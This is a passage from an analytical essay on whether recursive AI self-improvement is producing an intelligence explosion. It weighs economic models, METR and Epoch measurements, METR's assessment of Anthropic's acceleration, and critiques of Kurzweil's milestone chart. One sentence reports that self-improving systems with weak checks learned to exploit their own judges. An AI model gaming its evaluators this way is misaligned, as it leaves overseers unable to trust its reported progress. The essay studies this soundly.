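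The baseline version of the model, which counts raw computing power, gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing looked like strong substitutes. A second version counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. These models have grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no additional progress.

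The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions about an explosion, depending on whether progress requires experiments at the frontier. Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The finding of strong substitution depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

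Better research methods could loosen the constraint. If AI systems learned to predict how a large model would behave from ever smaller experiments, they could run more useful tests on the same chips. Otherwise, acceleration would require the slower hardware loops that Forethought describes as well as the software loop.

### Estimates of the returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and lead to fast progress. Whitfill and Wu draw a more cautious conclusion from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, in which returns above the threshold were possible but the evidence was imperfect and varied between areas.

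The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are more doubtful in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. These findings make an explosion less likely without ruling it out. Even at r = 1.5, ideas get harder to find and each doubling takes more research. An explosion is ruled out in the simple model only if the difficulty rises faster than the number of artificial researchers, which puts r below 1.

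GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli (2026), drops the assumption that machines already do all the research. In this model, greater capability lets machines take over a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets them do more work per chip on the tasks they already do. If the number of chips and the human staff are fixed, an explosion requires each kind of progress to be fast enough on its own. Any tasks that machines cannot do become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes.

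Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the model's parameters at random from plausible ranges. That figure depends on the ranges chosen, and its closeness to half mostly reflects how inconclusive the data are. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, so measuring it better would help most. But Naam thinks the loop in today's systems would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026).

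The condition lets both those who expect an explosion and those who doubt it name the same quantity, r, and say which values would prove them wrong. This partly answers deBoer's complaint that no observation could count against the idea. But r is probably close enough to 1, and the measurements rough enough, that nobody should be confident whether it is above or below 1.

### Data and the problem of judging results

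Even a very high r would guarantee only an explosion in efficiency. Ord points out that the formula measures how much machine labour a given set of chips can supply, and that unlimited labour of today's kind might still do poorly on tasks that lack good training data or a reliable way to score answers.

Some data are easy to make. An AI system can write thousands of mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep the solutions that pass a check, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Other skills need experience that nobody has recorded. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, who says AI research requires skills such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and making chips. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their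 work aloud, gathering enough recordings for a first attempt would take months, and the attempt would fail. Such delays would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and Reed thinks they would stretch an explosion over several more years.

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI companies to get around the problem. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from far less data than machines do (a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours). A system that learned this efficiently could move into a new field with only a few human examples. He also notes that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that money doesn't solve everything. Experts in attacks must design the environments that teach models to resist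 them, and there are few such experts to hire. McIntyre has a commercial interest in the value of expert work, but he also deals with this shortage every day. Davidson expects automated researchers to make the breakthrough in learning that his case depends on, but Reed doubts that they would be good at that kind of breakthrough.

A system that improves itself also needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found this to be the common bottleneck. It ranks ways of judging results from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's assessment of its own work. Self-improvement has been strongest where the checks were most reliable. With weaker checks, systems have learned to exploit their own judges, or have reinforced their own mistakes by training on them. Nearly all the papers study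 systems that improve against a fixed external standard, so they provide little evidence about systems that also rewrite the standard. The most advanced work inside AI companies may not be published.

How much this limits an explosion depends on how easily results in AI research can be checked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks they can be checked much like results in mathematics, and expects AI to become as good at AI research as it has at mathematics. That is plausible for making a training run faster, because researchers can measure the time it takes and the resulting model's test score, but less plausible for deciding which question deserves months of work.

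A team based mainly at Princeton tested this harder kind of research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave the questions to AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they finished with more than half their budget for AI models unspent. Their own automated reviews caught many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Better checking alone would not fix this, because the agents failed partly by not acting on criticism. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that machines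 had written the work, and stronger models have appeared since.

Even if AI mastered the parts of research that are easy to check, its skill might not carry over to other work. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson asks whether intelligence consists of a few general methods of learning or a large collection of particular skills. If it consists of a few general methods, success in mathematics and coding would be a step towards competence in almost everything. Hanson doubts that such methods exist and suspects that machines would need separate training for many kinds of work.

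### Explosions that stop

A limit on efficiency could take effect only late in the acceleration. If efficiency can rise a thousandfold and no further, the r = 1.5 curve in the worked example reaches that limit in month 52, six months before the formula becomes infinite. Efficiency rises about thirtyfold in the year before that limit.

Self-improvement could slow from the start and still produce large gains quickly. The value of r determines whether each doubling of efficiency takes more or less time than the last, but not how long the first one takes. If automation suddenly gave a laboratory enough new researchers to cut the first doubling from twelve months to one, efficiency would rise thirty-two-fold in about ten months even at r = 0.7. Each doubling would take longer than the last, as a skeptic who predicted diminishing returns would expect, but institutions would still have had less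 than a year to respond.

The height of the ceiling on AI capability matters more than whether one exists. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well before the limits of physics or of intelligence itself, at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. If that level is only slightly above what people can do, the result might resemble an unusually good decade for technology. If it is far above, a century of technological progress could happen in a few years, and governments could face hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy in quick succession, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes.

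## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

If Good's loop has started, AI models should be improving faster than they used to, and AI's work on its successors should be the cause. Either could be true without the other. Progress could speed up because companies hire more researchers or buy more chips. AI could also do much of the research while the pace stays the same, if discoveries become harder to make about as fast as AI adds labour.

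### How the starting year changes the trend

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and recalculated how fast the best models' time horizon had been doubling. The estimated rate depends heavily on the first year included.

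| Models counted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 5 hours to 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

All three trends end with the same models, so a constant growth rate would have given three similar figures. Projected forward, the trend since 2024 reaches a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, a year and a half sooner than the trend since 2019.

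METR had previously estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months. It had suspected that they had been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update.

The estimates for single models are rough. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80 per cent success rate, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes. The January revision raised the first estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 14.5 hours to about 12.

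The correction barely affects the trend. A horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles eight times in two years, and a 20 per cent cut removes about a third of one doubling. If METR had cut the last models' horizons by the full 20 per cent and left the first models' unchanged, the doubling time would have lengthened from 89 days to about 93.

A bigger problem is that METR has few tasks hard enough for the best models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and longer tasks cost a lot to build and check. When the record was 12 hours, Fox warned in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the latest points could be well above or below the true values. By May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and said measurements above that were unreliable.

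The time horizon therefore cannot show whether progress changed pace later in 2026, when AI companies began to report large contributions from AI. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's tests of public models and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### A second yardstick

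The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The pace has changed little since then. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an average gain of about 16 points a year.

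A steady rise on this index still means exponential growth in the length of tasks. By Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, which is between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. On this measure, the doubling time shortened once, in 2024, and then stayed about the same, whereas it would have to keep shrinking for the curve to reach infinity.

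### When a short window is right

A trend measured over a short window is misleading when the window includes a one-time gain. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year for three years and by 15 in the fourth, because a single discovery adds 5 points. The trend in the fourth year is 50% steeper than before, but in the fifth year the score rises by only 10 points again. At the end of the fourth year, analysts couldn't distinguish this from a lasting change to 15 points a year. They would need scores from later models. The risk is greater if they choose where the window starts after seeing where the line turns upwards.

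A long window has the opposite fault, because it averages the current rate with an old one that may no longer apply. Forecasts based on the ECI's full history would have kept underestimating it long after its growth sped up. A recent window deserves more trust if something is known to have changed when it begins, or if the curve fitted to it predicts results left out of the fit.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) applied the second test. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The dates match only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five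 months after the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) appears to have sped up. However, there are too few models to date the change to the month.

The same explanation is a reason to expect the faster pace to end. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones. This was at first a small part of training, so companies could multiply their spending on it without raising the total much. Its share of the budget can grow tenfold from 1 per cent to 10, but once it reaches half, it can at most double. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI had not slowed by September 2026.

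The possibility of a one-time gain came up again in 2026 with Anthropic's models. The company's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on AECI, its own version of the index. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed, scored only one point above the trend. From these scores alone, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a lucky jump.

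### What the companies' own measures show

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Naam points out that on Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

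If Claude had done its 26 per cent of tasks instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 35 per cent faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people must supervise and correct what it does.

Two observations are also a poor basis for a forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If Claude's share was exactly 1 per cent in February, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 51 per cent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches about 92 per cent.

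OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's detailed figures, Naam found that its models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

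Epoch's rule of thumb would give GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-year, a horizon of about four hours at the same success rate, or 16 times as long. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI self-improvement, predicted about 11 hours by July, or 44 times as long. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ.

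The gap probably makes the models look somewhat weaker than they are. A researcher may step in to save time even when a model would eventually have succeeded, while on a benchmark the model is usually left to finish alone. But a company that wants to automate its research needs models that work on real projects, and OpenAI's models had not become noticeably more independent by July, despite better benchmark scores. The rejection of both agent-written papers in the Princeton-led experiment also suggests that models struggle to do real research on their own.

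### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders who rely on a company's figures depend on what the company chooses to count. Chen and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that its most neglected area was measuring self-improvement well enough to guide governance. METR then obtained unusual access to one company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal records and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on staff, training and the use of AI, but they did not test the unreleased models.

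METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Some members of its team disagreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI. METR found that it grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR dated each model by the day on which most Anthropic employees could use it, to place unreleased and public models on the same timeline.

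The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost no speed-up to explain, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

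The unreleased models are the best reason to believe that the speedup is lasting and not a one-time jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of them finished training between July and October. As thezvi grants, one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and the rate had otherwise stayed the same. The three later models continued the steeper trend, as we would expect if the change were lasting.

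They may also help explain why the ECI looks steady while Anthropic's index does not, since an index of public models leaves them out. The two indexes may also measure different abilities. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks in which a model acts on its own, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of the ECI. He thinks coding and these other tasks matter more for starting a feedback loop.

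Another possibility is that Anthropic was slow before October 2025 and then caught up. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the doubling comes from that low baseline, and 1.4 is the better estimate for the industry.

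Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but a company that wanted to impress investors would also have reason to withhold the details and publish the conclusion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

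METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The result exceeded expectations, which counts in METR's favour. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

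Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical document for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

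The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the speed of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

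### How much of the change is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

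The 80 per cent figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Brinsa recounts that another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole change. The benchmark trend turns upwards in October 2025, but by Anthropic's count Claude still led less than 1 per cent of research in February 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and thinks AI's role grew afterwards. Claude could still have helped people work faster before it led any research.

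Anthropic employees report much larger gains. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack in October, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's work as a whole could be going only twice as fast, if the part sped up 12 times had originally taken about 55 per cent of the time and the rest had not changed.

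METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In a trial in early 2025, open-source software developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a later round (METR 2026), returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both estimates were consistent with no gain. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, but it could not tell by how much, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may have gained the most.

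METR (2026) separately surveyed people on how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their productivity in earlier studies. METR (2026) also found that the staff survey Anthropic relied on in its February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions.

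Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Research needs more than code, so its output need not rise eightfold. For example, if code and everything else contribute equally and only code grows, output rises to the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. Kwa found that output more than doubled under every standard model he tried.

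His result holds only if each new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful when machines can produce long programs at almost no cost. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The calculation also concerns individual researchers' output, and a researcher who prepares experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them on.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from this dependence on chips. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If AI made them more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

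software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of that growth and computing power 45 per cent. If AI supplied four-fifths of the growth in labour, it would account for 44 per cent of the total growth. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half, and he says it does not depend on this particular equation.

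Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the whole gain. But the distinction matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because by Tadepalli's figures more than half of the acceleration has come from outside the software loop.

Robin Hanson lists several other readings of METR's result on his blog Overcoming Bias. One is that it shows a one-time jump, which the three unreleased models make less likely. Another is that benchmarks are close to their ceilings. This casts serious doubt on the size of the estimate, because once models solve nearly every task, a score depends heavily on assumptions about the few that remain. The estimate's wide range, from 1.1 to 2.9, reflects the same weakness.

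Companies may also be trying to improve benchmark scores rather than general ability. METR partly shares this concern, since its conclusion covers only well-specified tasks and AECI favours work that is easy to check. AI could improve at such work without getting better at choosing which questions to study. METR also thinks it could be underestimating the change, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

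Hanson also mentions a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning as a possible explanation for the acceleration, and METR's public findings do not rule this out. A company can move computing power from one kind of training to another while the total grows at its old rate. METR saw separate figures for each kind of training, but these were not made public, so outsiders cannot judge how well METR excluded this explanation. If it is right, the acceleration should fade as reinforcement learning reaches its maximum share of computing power.

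Hanson's last suggestion, that the figures reflect diminishing returns to money or hardware, is compatible with faster progress, because spending can grow faster than returns shrink. But if he is right, the faster pace would last only as long as investors kept increasing their spending.

### From a faster pace to a loop that sustains itself

If METR is right and AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, this could still be a one-time gain from adopting good coding agents, and the company could stay at the new pace for years. A self-sustaining loop requires each generation of models to raise the pace again, by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research.

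Naam distinguishes five types of AI self-improvement. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, AI works more and more independently but still faces diminishing returns. Only the fifth leads to runaway improvement and superintelligence. He sees real progress on the first two types, no clear evidence yet of the third and none of the fourth. METR's findings mostly fit the first type, since researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. The researchers also reported early signs that AI's fully independent contributions would soon play a larger role.

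Naam's estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself is easiest to grasp in a simplified form. Let one unit of improvement in AI lead, through better research, to *f* further units in the next round. Those lead to *f*² in the round after that, and so on, so the total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1/(1 − *f*)

as long as *f* is below 1. The loop sustains itself when *f* reaches 1. If it must become five to ten times stronger to get there, *f* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent to an improvement that people started.

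Naam made his estimate before METR published its assessment, and he says he could be wrong and that better data are needed. A doubling of pace at Anthropic suggests that the feedback may be stronger than he thought, but it does not give a value for *f*. METR compared Anthropic's pace in two periods, and its figure for AI's share of the change is a guess. Estimating *f* requires measuring how much an *additional* improvement in AI speeds up the next one while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. No AI company has published such a measurement, and the number of researchers at Anthropic was growing at the same time.

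Some of the data that METR could not publish may be relevant here. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or training data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, and it warned of a significant risk that the acceleration would increase. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current view. In his reply to METR, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress in the following weeks. Figures on how much each new model speeds up research, after allowing for extra staff and chips, would be more useful than another estimate of the total speed-up.

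## Does the chart of ever-closer paradigm shifts show real acceleration?

Kurzweil treated AI as the latest stage of an acceleration that began with the origin of life. If he was right, the faster progress at AI companies since 2024 continues a trend that is billions of years old, and anyone who expects it to fade is predicting a break from that trend. His main evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity".

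### How the chart works

Each point on the chart is a milestone in biological or technological history. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago it occurred, and its height shows how many years passed before the next milestone. The milestones run from the origin of life through the first mammals, upright walking, agriculture, writing, printing and the telephone to the personal computer. Kurzweil puts two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

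Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The milestones lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil reads the line as continual acceleration, with technology taking over smoothly from biology.

The axes alone do not create the slope. If milestones had always come a century apart, the line would be flat. A line that falls at 45 degrees means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the milestone's age, such as half.

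However, the axes make the line look tidier than the data. A gap twice as long as expected moves a point by less than a third of one step, on a chart with about eight steps. Points also cannot appear above the diagonal, whatever happened in history. The next milestone on the list must already have happened, so the gap after a milestone cannot be longer than its age.

Kurzweil also plotted the same data on a linear time axis. Almost all the milestones then cluster at the right-hand edge, and he remarked that most key events seem to have happened "recently". A skeptic who suspects recency bias would expect this clustering.

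### A straight line from a constant rate

A list of milestones could produce Kurzweil's line without any acceleration. Suppose that an important event has happened every ten years on average throughout history. A list includes every such event from the last twenty years, but the chance that it includes an older one is 20 divided by the event's age in years. An event from a century ago has a 20 per cent chance of being listed, and one from 10,000 years ago has a 0.2 per cent chance.

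Listed events then occur at a rate of 0.1 × 20/*a*, or 2/*a*, per year at age *a*. The chance that no listed event falls between age *a* and a more recent age *b* is (*b*/*a*)². The average wait from a listed event at age *a* to the next one is therefore about *a*/3.

| Years before the list is made | Important events | Events on the list | Average gap after a listed event at the start of the period |
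|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 4.6 | 33,000 years |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 900 | 4.6 | 3,300 years |
| 1,000 to 100 | 90 | 4.6 | 330 years |

Important events are equally common in all three periods, but the gaps on the list shrink tenfold from one row to the next. On Kurzweil's axes, the gaps would scatter around a straight line falling at 45 degrees. They would seem to be heading for zero in the year the author wrote the list. An author with the same habits writing in 1800 would have produced the same line, with the gaps seeming to reach zero in 1800.

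The example depends on how quickly old events drop out. If the chance of being listed fell with the square root of age, the line would be only half as steep. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, gave a reason to expect something close to the steeper version. He noticed that notable events seemed to be converging on a date in this century, but he advised readers to be skeptical of such plots. He suggested that personal memory and history books may both give equal space to periods that get longer the further back they lie, such as the last ten years and the ninety before that. The table follows this pattern, with each period ten times as long as the one below it but contributing the same number of events. Only experiments and surveys on historical memory can show how strong any such effect is.

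### Fifteen lists from the same century

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events in Kurzweil's chart, which include the first mammals, the first primates and several stages of human ancestry. Myers pointed out that biologists could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, so a chart for cows would match the human one for its first few billion years.

His objection is that the milestones crowd towards the present because of the species chosen as the endpoint. Biologists sort every species into nested groups, from large and old ones, such as the animals, to small and young ones, such as a single genus. Anyone who traces the ancestry of a living species through these groups, even a cow's, will tend to find the same crowding.

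In his book, Kurzweil had already replied to the charge that he chose events to suit his case. He plotted fifteen lists of important events together, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed on dates and on which events mattered, so the line became a thicker band, but its slope was the same. This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on Kurzweil's own selection of events.

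Combining fifteen authors' lists cancels out errors that differ from author to author, but it cannot remove an error that they all share. The combined lists are therefore much weaker evidence against recency bias, because all fifteen authors looked back from roughly the same date. Each would tend to include more recent events than distant ones, and adding a sixteenth list from the same period would not help. A useful comparison would need lists written in other centuries.

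The lists were not fully independent either. Two of the fifteen came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected much of the data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that only twelve were independent. One of the others had arrived without dates, which he supplied, and another consisted of his own guesses. The twelve independent lists heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with dates. Most of the others covered the specialist's own field, so experts on human origins added many events from the last few million years that had no counterpart in the lists of experts on other periods.

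Modis merged 302 events from these lists into 28 "canonical" milestones, and Kurzweil used them to show that the trend became clearer once the noise was removed. The spacing of the milestones is strikingly regular. In 26 of the 27 gaps, the time to the next milestone is between 35 and 75 per cent of the milestone's age in 2000, and typically about half. If events had fallen at random with an average gap of half their age, the gaps would be spread evenly from almost zero to almost the full age.

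The merging probably explains much of this regularity. Modis sorted the events into time periods that grow longer further back and turned each cluster into a single milestone. Periods like these would produce gaps that shrink steadily towards the present from almost any crowded list of events. He says he chose the divisions based on the clusters, so the pattern may not be entirely of his making. Even so, the neat final line is weak evidence about history, because the merging removed the scatter that could have counted against it.

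### Does the line always point to "now"?

Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, which they were not.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly turns Drum's joke into a general argument. Kelly claims that anyone who plotted the same graph at any time in history would have found a singularity about to happen, including Benjamin Franklin in 1800, and that someone in 3006 will find one too. He calls the singularity a mirage that moves with the observer.

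Kelly is right that an exponential curve has no special point. On an ordinary chart it seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends, so the steep part is no sign that a crisis is close. But his claim that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present is wrong, because evenly spaced events give a flat line. Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800 if he had favoured recent events, as the author in the example did. If he had used only the pre-1800 part of Modis's list, the gaps would have been too few and too irregular to fix a date to within a century.

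Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a line on a logarithmic time axis cannot be extended to the present, and that the charts were meant only to show past acceleration. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth looks the same at every point on the curve, but argued that its effects change. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the later doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed ordinary life.

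This defence is sound, but if the chart cannot be extended, it is not a countdown, despite its title. It gives no date for a singularity and no reason to think that one is close. Kurzweil must draw those conclusions from his other evidence, such as the falling price of computing.

Kurzweil added that one could extend the trend by plotting the gaps on a logarithmic axis against time on an ordinary one. A steady exponential speed-up would then appear as a straight line, but the line through Modis's milestones bends downwards ever more steeply until the twentieth century. The gaps halved roughly every 2,400 years from about 2900 BC to AD 560, every 600 years until the Renaissance, every 230 until the Industrial Revolution and every 95 until 1900. The line then almost levels off, with a gap of 50 years starting in 1900 and a gap of 45 years after it.

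Kelly's argument also does not rule out a singularity that comes as an abrupt change in society. When he reissued the essay in 2026, a reader objected that such a change can happen even while the underlying trend stays smooth. Someone who appears to be Kelly replied, agreeing that it could come "any day now". Good's intelligence explosion would be a change of this kind.

### The milestones that did not arrive

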